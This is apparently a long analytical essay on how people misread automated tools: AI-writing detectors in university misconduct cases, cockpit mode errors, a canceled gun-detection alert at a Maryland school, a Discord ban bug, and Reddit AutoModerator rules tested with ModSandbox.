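For essays written at home, the base rate of AI use is now closer to 30% than to 1%. Isley and colleagues examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program that forbade the use of AI. In 2025, GPTZero labeled 29% of the essays "AI" with high confidence, and 56% of applicants had at least one such essay. Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian university submissions between October 2025 and April 2026, and more than 80% AI text in a tenth of them (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These estimates also depend on detectors, but a false positive rate of about one percent could not produce numbers this large.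 In a supervised exam without internet access, the base rate might still be close to zero, and the same flag would be much weaker evidence.

Even when 98% of flags are right, the detector wrongly flags 70 of the 10,000 essays. The 98% is also an average over all flagged students, and a flagged student with a month of drafts is less likely to have used AI than one with none.

### When AI wrote the words but nobody broke a rule

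A detector can correctly flag prose as AI-written even when the student has broken no rule. Many institutions let students use AI to polish their prose but not to write their essays. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, distinguish the writer of a text's prose from the source of its ideas, either of which can be a person or a machine. If a student thinks through an argument and submits a chatbot's rewording of it, the ideas are the student's but the prose is the chatbot's, and a detector of AI prose may well flag it.

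Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how often detectors flag abstracts that an AI has polished. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 abstracts of published papers and make it sound more human. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

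Karr and colleagues call these rewrites light edits and a stand-in for permitted help, but the prompt invited Gemini to reword whole sentences, which many universities would forbid. More limited help may be less likely to be flagged. When the NeurIPS organizers had GPT-5.5 proofread or lightly edit passages from ten older papers, Pangram flagged none of the results, though ten papers are too few to rule out an occasional error.

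Whether a flagged student broke a rule depends on the rule. ACU's policy banned unauthorized paraphrasing and translation tools as well as generative AI, so a reworded essay could be a violation there and acceptable elsewhere. In the class where AI use is common, suppose three in ten of the correctly flagged students had used AI only in permitted ways. Then about 68% of all flagged students, not 98%, broke a rule.

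Determined cheats can also avoid the detector. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and the two detectors then caught fewer than 4% of them. An honest student who had openly used AI to improve her English would have been more likely to be flagged.

### The Australian Catholic University case

The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that internal documents at ACU listed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not comment on how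 many students ACU had wrongly accused.

Many of the accused may have broken the rules, and a dismissal may mean only that the evidence was weak. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If only half of the confirmed breaches involved AI, the other half must have come from the 10% of referrals that did not involve AI, so at most 20% of referrals can have led to a confirmed breach. Another quarter were dismissed, so more than half must have ended in some other way, perhaps with a lesser finding, or else the 90% figure is too high.

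Some students were wrongly accused. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student gave the university dozens of pages of evidence after a report highlighted 84% of his essay. When he asked for the university's other evidence, it sent him the same essay without the highlighting. ACU eventually cleared him too.

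Integrity officers emailed students asking for their handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. Notes and drafts can show how an essay developed. A search history that shows no chatbot use proves much less, because the student could have used another device. An innocent student could therefore give up her privacy and still not clear her name. Broadley said ACU had since stopped making these requests.

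Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But Bergin reports that emails and other documents show that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts may be partly true if some investigators dismissed these cases and others pursued them.

On 12 March 2025, ACU told staff that it would pilot turning the detector off from the following Monday (ACU, 2025). According to Bergin, the university had found the tool ineffective and had known of problems with it for more than a year.

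The published accounts do not show what ACU's investigators thought the percentage meant. They may have misread 84% as the probability of guilt, or they may have known it was a share of text but relied on it too much, never considering that the detector might be wrong. The email to the paramedic student is consistent with either explanation.

### Why the warning to staff was not enough

ACU told lecturers on its staff page not to forward an allegation based only on the score, and Turnitin gives similar advice. Broadley's statement implies that some lecturers did so anyway, since ACU could have dismissed such cases only if someone had forwarded them.

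One reason may be that the page weakened its own warning. A lecturer who reads that the tool has "98 per cent confidence" has little reason to expect more evidence to change her mind. The page mentioned false positives but gave no rate for them, and it did not explain that how likely a flag is to be correct depends on how many students use AI. It did warn that scores below 20% were less reliable, and Turnitin now hides those scores.

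The other evidence that ACU suggested varied widely in quality. Invented references are a strong sign of AI use, because a student who had read her sources would rarely make them up. But the list also included an "absence of typographical errors", which good students achieve without AI, and repetitive or slightly off-topic material, which weak students produce without it. Error-free, conventional prose may also have helped raise the score, in which case noticing it adds little to the score as evidence. A lecturer who added "no typos" to the form could therefore mistakenly think she had corroborated the flag.

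Staff were also short of time and training. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and a vice-president of the staff union, told the ABC that her colleagues were "struggling to keep up" and generally knew little about AI. She said policies on its use were missing or changed every semester. Students waited months for decisions, and in one letter the university blamed the delay on the number of referrals and a lack of staff.

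A hearing at the University of Melbourne suggests that doubts about the tool can come too late, after a student has already been accused. The students' union, UMSU, describes a student who prepared for an interrogation but was asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. According to the student, someone at the hearing then admitted that both sides knew the detector was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

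### How accurate detectors were by 2026

Much of the bad reputation of detectors comes from a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so the essays were more likely to pass as human once AI had actually edited them.

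The best detectors have since improved a lot. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from 2020 to 2022. They assume the essays are human-written because the last deadline fell a day after ChatGPT's release. The ranges below cover the three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
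| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The false positive rate rises roughly tenfold or more if a university also counts "mixed" labels and, with GPTZero, low-confidence results as positives. In 2025 Pangram labeled 23% of the essays "AI" and another 11% "mixed". If about two-thirds of the essays that year were human-written, and Pangram erred on them as often as it had in 2022, then about one "mixed" label in six was wrong, compared with fewer than one "AI" label in 100. An overseer who treats the two labels alike would overlook most of this difference in reliability. Isley and colleagues found no sign that the false positive rate was higher for international applicants.

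The table also shows how errors accumulate when the same person submits several essays. If errors were independent, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1% per essay, and about a 4% chance at a rate of 0.1%. In practice, errors may fall repeatedly on students with a certain writing style.

Newer tests give even lower false positive rates. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of fully AI-written ones. With no false positives in a sample that size, the true rate for similar documents is probably below about 0.03%. The researchers excluded texts that weren't in English or whose human authorship was doubtful.

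General-purpose chatbots can now do as well. With a careful prompt, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687. This does not justify the Texas instructor who asked ChatGPT about his students' essays in 2023, because even in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time in a smaller sample.

A detector's accuracy can drop when a new AI model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught most rewrites by that company's next model, but they caught only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a new model from Meta. The detector Pangram also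 missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, though it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts.

A lower detection rate makes a flag less reliable even if the false positive rate stays the same. Suppose every AI user in the class where AI use is common switched to a model that the detector caught only 3.8% of the time. The detector would flag 114 AI-written essays and the same 70 human ones, so only 62% of its flags would be right.

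Using more detectors makes false accusations more likely if one positive result is enough to accuse someone. Nakajima and Mizuno tested 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, and 12% of human abstracts were flagged by at least one. A suspicious teacher who tries one website after another until she gets a positive result makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

None of these measurements covers the Turnitin detector that ACU used in 2024. The University of Melbourne complains in its guide that criticism of Turnitin often relies on tests of other detectors, but praise of Turnitin often relies on them too.

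### The case for using detectors

Defenders of detectors can argue that people will suspect AI use even without software, and that they are worse than software at recognizing it. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one essay that GPTZero had labeled AI and one it had labeled human, the officers would have rated the first as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A university that bans detectors may act on such hunches instead.

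An "AI" label from one of the best detectors on a long English text is also likely to be right. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 95%, about 91% of flags would be correct even if only 1% of essays were AI-written. If 30% were, more than 99% of flags would be correct. Results on very short texts call for more caution, as Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR.

The NeurIPS organizers tried to use a detector in this way. For their 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a point of view, they allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram scored 28% of the submissions at 100%, and the organizers found that share surprisingly high. They tested Pangram on 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%. They then switched to the 100-word windows, which reduced the share of submissions scoring at least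 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

The organizers rejected 178 papers. For another 123, which scored between 80% and 90%, they asked for a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI edits. In 101 of the rejections, they combined the score with other evidence, such as authors' statements that they had not used AI. They rejected the other 77 papers on a score of at least 90% alone, ordinarily without appeal. Their tests make it unlikely that many of those 77 were human-written, but do less to rule out that some authors had AI reword a finished argument and thought this was copy-editing.

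ACU's experience shows that switching off a detector does not end the accusations. In September 2025, six months after the university switched its detector off, students were still complaining online about being accused. One wrote, "Apparently I've used AI to create someone's heart rate", and asked how else to write a heart rate.

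## Mistaking the status of an alert or the effect of a command

An overseer can know what a tool is for and how to read its output, and still be wrong about what it is currently doing. She may treat an alert as live after a colleague has canceled it, or press a button that normally lifts a ban and not realize that the ban is still in force.

### Mode errors in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have studied such mistakes since airliners became heavily automated. A mode is a setting that changes what a machine's controls do, and a mode error is an input that would be right in one mode but is made in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example.

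In February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. During the approach the pilot had apparently selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, this routine input switched the automation to a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, regardless of altitude limits the crew has programmed. The pilot probably didn't expect the mode to change, so he had little reason to check the display. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

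*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the book *Behind Human Error*, attributes mode errors to the person and the machine together. The user has to lose track of the current mode, and the machine has to respond differently to the same input in different modes. Better training or better design could therefore, in principle, prevent the error.

Training can fail under pressure. In a flight simulator in the early 1990s, 20 airline pilots had to abort a takeoff while the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was on. Thirteen did not realize that it was controlling the engines. Three could describe afterwards what it had been doing but had not used that knowledge during the abort. The other four managed the automation correctly, but one of them said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what was happening.

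A shared system is also harder to keep track of, because one person can change its state without the others noticing. This happened at a school in Maryland.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. When the software finds a likely gun, the company's staff first review the image and decide whether to forward it, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?* Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which no further action is taken.

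On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened | Status of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert | Awaiting review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative looked at the images and canceled the alert | Canceled |
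| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | Canceled |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Canceled |

The police department's representative had therefore helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the department's first officer arrived. By then, a request to check whether an object was a gun had become a report of a weapon.

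Allen and his friends describe what followed in a lawsuit they filed in November 2026. According to the summary in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When the officers found no weapon, one remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

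### Who had the job of acting on the alert

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, but only the safety department was responsible for validating or canceling it. Baltimore County Public Schools said other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The district expects an administrator worried about an alert to speak directly to the central safety staff.

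The principal did not know the safety staff had canceled the alert. It is less clear whether she knew she was receiving it only for awareness. Knowing either fact would probably have prevented the police response. If she had known the alert was canceled, she would have had no reason to report a gun. If she had thought it was live but left the decision to the safety staff, they could have told her it was canceled.

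The incident meets the test for an error caused by misreading, assuming the principal would not have made the call if she had taken in the cancellation. Her mistake resembled a mode error because the same picture means different things depending on the alert's status. The picture is weak evidence of a gun before anyone at the district has reviewed the alert, a reason to send police after a reviewer validates it, and a reason to do nothing after a reviewer cancels it.

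Past alerts suggest that an alert is weak evidence until the district reviews it. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. If the two figures cover the same alerts, the police needed to know about fewer than one in 2,500 of the flagged objects. The students' lawsuit says that the software gave a 90% probability that the Kenwood image contained a gun. It also says that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, this second claim goes further than the evidence, because some of the alerts that didn't require notifying the police were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The 99% figure is also a share of alerts, not a false positive rate.

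A principal who sees a possible gunman outside her school and believes that nobody has dealt with him can hardly be expected to treat the message as information only. Missing a real gun could get people killed. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, and another lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's system was running but failed to detect his handgun before he fired.

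By 7:17 p.m., 13 minutes after the alert, no police had come, which was her one clue that the alert was no longer live. The safety staff would have called the police within a few minutes if they had validated it, so either they had canceled it or something had gone wrong. But to draw that conclusion, she would have had to know the procedure well and think it through while looking at what might be a gun. Like the pilots in the simulator, she might have been able to explain the procedure afterwards and still not have used it in time.

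### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner's account of the report, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general concluded that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text ...".

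The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds. Examining the picture closely was a sensible way to find out whether the object was a gun, but it kept her attention on the video when the cancellation, which mattered more, was in another message.

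The district told investigators that it had trained principals and other administrators in person before switching Omnilert on, but they could not verify this because it provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. So nobody outside the district can tell whether the principal learned what an "awareness" message required of her.

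The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages. The app would show everyone an alert in the same format, but it would help most if the cancellation appeared on the same screen as the picture, since a separate notice in the app could be as easy to miss as a separate text. If fewer people received alerts, fewer might act on a canceled one, but there is a good argument for keeping the principal on the list, because she would need to know at once in a real emergency.

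The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and its police partners that month. In its first response, a week after the incident, it had also promised reminders and training. Training could teach principals whom to call but would not make the cancellation easier to see.

The inspector general also found no racial bias in the alert, since the software detects objects and doesn't use race as a factor. Allen is Black. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not convinced and asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. His question was about the principal's decision, which the finding about the software doesn't cover.

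### The claim that the system worked as designed

After the incident, the district and Omnilert both said the system had worked as intended. The system sent the district's trained reviewers an image that might show a gun, and within two minutes they correctly decided that it did not. The false alarm at the first stage wasn't a malfunction, because the system's makers expect false alarms and have people check them.

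Accounts of what set off the alarm differ. The Banner reports that a company spokesperson blamed the picture, in which the bag resembled a gun partly because of the way the light fell on it. But the inspector general's report states that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". It attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. The two explanations may be partly compatible, since Matthews reports that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties. In either case, the software wrongly detected a gun, and the reviewers corrected the error.

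The defense is weaker for what happened after the review, because a notification system can work as intended and still make a misreading likely. The inspector general found that the design of the alerts could lead people to overlook cancellations, and that school procedures allowed canceled alerts to reach the police as possible active threats.

By November 2026 Omnilert had changed its tone. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), a spokesman apologized to the students and said that what they went through "should not have happened". The company added that the school had told everyone who received the alert that it was canceled, and that a canceled alert needs to stay canceled. But sending a notice does not ensure that anyone reads it. The principal had overlooked hers, and according to the lawsuit, the officers who responded had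 not seen the cancellation either.

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students also allege school officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district had a protocol for false alerts, and its reviewers followed it successfully, but the district lacked a reliable way to stop someone outside the review from passing a canceled alert to the police. The students want a court to bar the district and police from using Omnilert until they introduce adequate verification procedures and training.

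### The Discord bans

At Kenwood, the cancellation worked, but the principal didn't notice it. On the chat platform Discord, the software kept users banned after moderators had cleared them of wrongdoing.

Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. It looks for similar images as well as identical ones, so it sometimes flags harmless pictures. According to the company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, the software is then supposed to pause the user's uploads temporarily while a member of the Trust and Safety team reviews the image. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the user should be able to carry on as before.

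In May 2026 a bug began causing the software to ban accounts instead of pausing their uploads. The bug also meant that when reviewers cleared an account, the ban "just stayed in place", in Discord's words. The problem came to public attention in early July, when users reported bans for posting chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories, all of which contain grids. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that one user said Discord had permanently suspended him for child sexual abuse material after he posted a Minecraft screenshot.

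Discord gave its counts in pieces, and they add up to two different totals, both above 8,000. According to the record in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), Discord's support team began a thread on X by saying that about 200 accounts had been banned over the weekend. Further down, it said that about 8,200 accounts had been affected between May and the previous week, "plus the 200 more this past weekend", which makes about 8,400. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, counted about 200 over the weekend and about 8,000 more since May, or about 8,200 in all. The support team may have added the weekend's 200 to a total that already included them, though rounding could also explain the difference.

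Grids were a small part of the problem. Vishnevskiy said the weekend's 200 bans involved grid-like images, while the other 8,000 involved "other benign images". Some news reports gave the impression that all the bans involved chessboards and Minecraft. If Discord had stopped its software from flagging only grids, most people in the same position would still have been banned.

Discord said it had restored every affected account. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that other users disputed this in a note attached to Discord's post on X.

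### A malfunction that made correct training false

The original bans were sanction errors caused by a malfunction, since no one had decided to impose them. The reviewers' part in what followed is harder to classify. If Discord had taught them that a flagged user's uploads are paused and that clearing the user ends the restriction, that would have accurately described the design, but it was false for more than 8,000 accounts from May to July.

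A reviewer who relied on that training would have had a false belief about the state of the account and about what her command did, which fits the definition of a misreading. But under the test, her misreading did not cause the sanction error, because she already understood how the tool was designed to work. She needed information about that particular account. No manual could have corrected her, and more training on the design would only have made her more confident in a belief that was no longer true.

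The second fault did much more damage than the first. If clearing an account had lifted the ban, a wrongly banned user would have lost access only until someone reviewed the image. Instead, users stayed banned even after a reviewer correctly cleared their accounts.

The bans also misled people outside the company. A user who knows that Discord's staff review flagged images may reasonably conclude from a permanent ban that a person looked at his chessboard and decided it was abuse. The Windows Central writer found it hard to imagine a reviewer making that decision. According to Discord, the reviewers had cleared the accounts.

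### What the reviewers needed to see

Discord's statement does not describe the reviewers' screen. The screen may have shown the bans without anyone realizing they were wrong, or it may have shown only the flagged image and the buttons for making a decision.

To be useful, the display would have had to check the account after the command and report its status, such as "You cleared this user. Account status: banned." This would have bridged what Norman calls the gulf of evaluation, because the reviewer could have compared the result with what she intended. A message such as "Account cleared" would not have helped if it only confirmed that she had pressed the button. Showing the account status at the start of the review would also have exposed the first fault, because she would have seen "banned" where she expected "uploads paused".

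Signaling a failure only by leaving something out is much less effective. In the simulator experiment, the pilots also lost the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicators disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. If Discord's software normally notified reviewers when it restored an account, a missing notice would have been even easier to overlook, especially for a reviewer who had already moved on to the next image.

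A single reviewer might also dismiss one odd status as a delay. Her managers would have had stronger evidence from a count of accounts that were still banned after reviewers had cleared them. That count should stay close to zero, apart from users banned for something else. With about 8,000 wrongful bans between May and early July, it would have grown by more than 100 a day on average, and within a week someone would have had good reason to investigate.

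At Kenwood, the equivalent would have been the words "Canceled at 7:06 p.m." across the video itself, where zooming in could not hide them. The principal would have seen the alert's status while examining the student's hand. If she sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, as the lawsuit alleges, he would have seen the status too.

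## Writing moderation rules without being able to foresee what they will remove

Discord's reviewers dealt with one account at a time, so a status line could have shown each of them whether her command had worked. An automatic rule may act on thousands of posts, most of them not yet written. The moderator who writes it has to predict its effect from its wording and her memory of what people usually post.

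### How AutoModerator applies a rule

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's discussion communities, called subreddits. Many of them use AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts and comments against rules the moderators have written. Chad Birch, a Reddit moderator, developed it in 2013, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites Reddit's figures showing that AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed.

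An AutoModerator rule consists of one or more checks and an action. Some checks look for listed words, phrases or patterns in a part of the post, such as the title. Others cover the length of the post, the number of user reports, or the age and reputation of the author's account. The action might be to remove the post, hold it until a moderator has reviewed it, or leave a comment. A post meets a word check if it contains any of the listed words, but the rule acts only on posts that meet all of its checks.

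A rule applies only to content posted after the moderator saves the rule, so saving it doesn't show her which of last week's posts it would have removed.

### A rule that removes the wrong posts

Suppose a moderator of a fitness community wants to remove posts about trenbolone, a steroid known as "tren". She writes:

```
type: submission
title (includes): ["tren"]
body (includes): ["tren"]
action: remove
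```

The first line limits the rule to posts, not comments. She chooses `includes`, which finds the letters anywhere in the text, because she also wants to catch "trenbolone". She writes one line for the title and one for the body because she wants to remove a post that mentions the drug in either place.

She has made two mistakes. AutoModerator requires both lines to match, so it removes a post only if the letters "tren" appear in both the title and the body. Those letters also occur inside "strength", a common word in a fitness community. The table shows what happens to four posts under her rule and two possible repairs. The first repair joins the two fields with a plus sign, so a match in either is enough. The second also replaces `includes` with `includes-word`, which matches only whole words.

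| Title | Body | Rule as written | `title+body (includes)` | `title+body (includes-word)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is tren worth it? | Thinking of starting next month | Stays | Removed | Removed |
| My tren results | Six weeks of tren, with photos | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Strength program for beginners? | I want more strength before ski season | Removed | Removed | Stays |
| Knee pain after squats | Can I still do strength work? | Stays | Removed | Stays |

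She will probably hear about "Is tren worth it?" first, because it stays on the site and members can report it. She then realizes that AutoModerator required both lines to match, and she joins them. AutoModerator now removes every post that mentions strength. Her original mistake had limited the damage from the other one, because a post had to match both lines to be removed.

To find out about the strength posts, she would have to search the moderation log or wait for an author to complain, and many never do. She might also miss the error in the log. If she has set it to record the matched text, the entry will show "tren", which looks like a correct removal unless she opens the post. Submitting a test post from a second account would not help either, since she would naturally write one about tren, and the rule would remove it as expected.

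A real filter made the same match. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit comment about people who "were already too entrenched in education". AutoModerator removed the comment and gave the reason "Transgender Topic ban; Matched: 'tren'".

Matching whole words prevents this kind of error but not others. A rule in *Reddit Automod Script*, which rajtilakjee (2023) shared online, holds posts that contain the whole word "war" or "ban". It would leave "warm" and "banana" alone but catch a question about a war film. On Discord, according to its *Auto Moderation* page, a plain keyword matches only whole words, and a moderator adds asterisks to find it inside longer ones. Someone who moderates on both Reddit and Discord could easily confuse their different conventions, as Norman observed of people who use similar devices.

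The fitness moderator might know what `includes` does and still not think of "strength". Her false belief would then be about this rule, not about AutoModerator in general. A manual could explain the option but couldn't list every innocent word that contains her keyword, so she would need to see what the rule did to real posts.

### What moderators said about their own rules

Researchers had called for such help by 2019. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators. They concluded that moderators needed audit tools to tune their automatic rules. According to Song and colleagues, they also found that only a few moderators actively configured AutoModerator, because it was hard to learn. Other moderators may therefore have had to defend removals made under rules they could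 not read.

Song and colleagues first surveyed 50 Reddit moderators, mainly to find people to interview. The survey asked whether the moderators knew how to configure AutoModerator and whether they did so themselves. The difficulties the researchers describe come from interviews with five of these moderators, all men, lasting 40 to 70 minutes each.

The moderators had no way to estimate a rule's effect in advance. Two of them submitted test posts from fake accounts, but a few invented posts are a poor sample of what a community writes. Once a rule was running, they found it hard to detect posts it had wrongly removed. One said he would not see them unless he searched the log, which he didn't do often.

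Moderators also had trouble repairing a rule after they found an error. One with four years' experience described the task as pattern recognition, or spotting the difference between good posts and bad ones. That takes practice, and a new moderator has seen few examples of either. Even people who knew AutoModerator well could not always tell which part of a rule had caught a post. One self-described expert said it occasionally caught a comment and he couldn't work out which word had triggered it.

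### Testing a rule on old posts

In response, Song and colleagues built ModSandbox, which lets a moderator test a draft rule on past posts from her community without affecting the real site. Posts that the rule catches turn blue, and a bar shows their share of the total. In the researchers' illustration, a rule looking for "IT" and "engineer" in a forum about computing careers catches more than 70% of the posts, probably because "IT" also matches the word "it".

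ModSandbox also ranks posts by how likely the rule is to have misjudged them. The moderator supplies a few examples of posts she wants to catch, and a language model converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts that the rule catches even though their meaning is far from the examples go near the top of a list of possible false alarms, while those it passes over despite being close to the examples go near the top of a list of possible misses. She can collect the real errors in a separate panel while she revises the rule. Another panel counts the posts each keyword catches, and ModSandbox highlights the matched letters in the text. The fitness moderator would have seen a screen full of blue posts with "tren" highlighted inside "strength".

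Song and colleagues tested ModSandbox with seven Reddit moderators and three moderators of Korean online communities. Half of the ten had little or no experience with AutoModerator. They worked with a week of real posts from the careers forum r/cscareerquestions. In one task they had to catch posts asking how to get a computing job without a relevant degree, and in the other, posts related to COVID-19. For each task, they first wrote the best rule they could with a basic system that let them browse and search the posts, then revised it with ModSandbox.

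The rules became more elaborate. In the task about degrees, the average participant's rules grew from 10.6 keywords and phrases to 16.8, and from 2.2 checks to 3.7. In the COVID-19 task, they grew from 5.9 keywords and phrases to 8.1, and from 1.8 checks to 2.6. In the task about degrees, seven of the ten participants' rules caught posts that were more similar to the examples after the participants used ModSandbox. The increase was statistically significant for three participants, all of whom had configured AutoModerator before.

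The ranking of likely errors worked well for posts about degrees, which tended to resemble one another, and put many of the target posts near the top. For posts about COVID-19, it did no better than sorting by date or votes, probably because people mentioned the pandemic in posts on many different subjects. Participants still rated it the most useful feature, at an average of 5.7 out of 7.

None of these results measures how many innocent posts the rules caught. Song and colleagues hired two people to label which posts each rule should catch, but the two often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for the task about degrees and 0.67 for the other. The researchers therefore did not grade the participants' rules against the labels.

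The similarity score is a weak substitute. It came from the same calculation that ModSandbox used to suggest errors, so following the suggestions would tend to raise a participant's score even if some suggestions were wrong. Longer rules are not necessarily more accurate either. One participant said his rules had become so muddled that he was getting too many false positives. Everyone also used ModSandbox second, after practicing on the same task, and no comparison group spent the extra time revising rules with the basic system. Finally, the rules in both tasks only triggered a helpful comment, so participants had less reason to worry about innocent posts than if the rules had removed posts.

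The study shows that moderators can learn to use a dry run within a two-hour session, and that most changed a rule they had presented as their best attempt. It cannot show how many sanction errors a dry run prevents. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign moderators to write removal rules with or without a dry run, then count the wrong removals using labels that the community's own moderators agree on.

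A dry run can also miss rare errors. If a rule wrongly catches one post in 5,000, a test on 1,000 old posts has about an 82% chance of including none of these errors, since (1 − 1/5,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.82. Such a test would immediately expose a rule that wrongly removes every post about strength, but it might well miss one that wrongly removes only posts containing "entrenched". A test on old posts also can't reveal errors involving words that enter use later, as "COVID" did in 2020.

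### How often moderators overrule automatic removals

Alipour and colleagues studied what happens to automatic decisions in practice, using moderation logs from 24 subreddits that choose to publish them. Many of these subreddits are political or controversial. The logs cover the five years up to November 2022 and contain nearly 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took different actions on the same comment.

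According to the paper, about one case in seven was disputed, and 46% of the disputed cases involved at least one automated moderator. Fewer cases may have been disputed, because the paper gives the one-in-seven figure (13.5%) as a share of moderation actions, and a disputed case always contains at least two actions. If the numerator also counts actions, at most about 8% of cases were disputed.

When an automated moderator acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. In disputes where a person made the final decision after an automated one, the usual pattern was a removal followed directly by a human approval. According to the paper, these make up 87% of all disputes, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that 54% of disputes involved only humans.

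Such reversals don't prove that anyone misunderstood a rule. A moderator may set AutoModerator to hold every doubtful comment for review, knowing that most are harmless. Each time a colleague approves one, the log records a dispute, even though the rule worked as intended. Moderators may also remove a whole discussion while they decide what to do about it, then restore it. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because a moderator or bot had put their entire thread under review.

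People can also understand a tool perfectly and still disagree about the rules. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones, and whether someone is trolling depends on what he intended. Alipour and colleagues treat the last decision in each case as the correct one, but in a disagreement like this the last moderator could be wrong.

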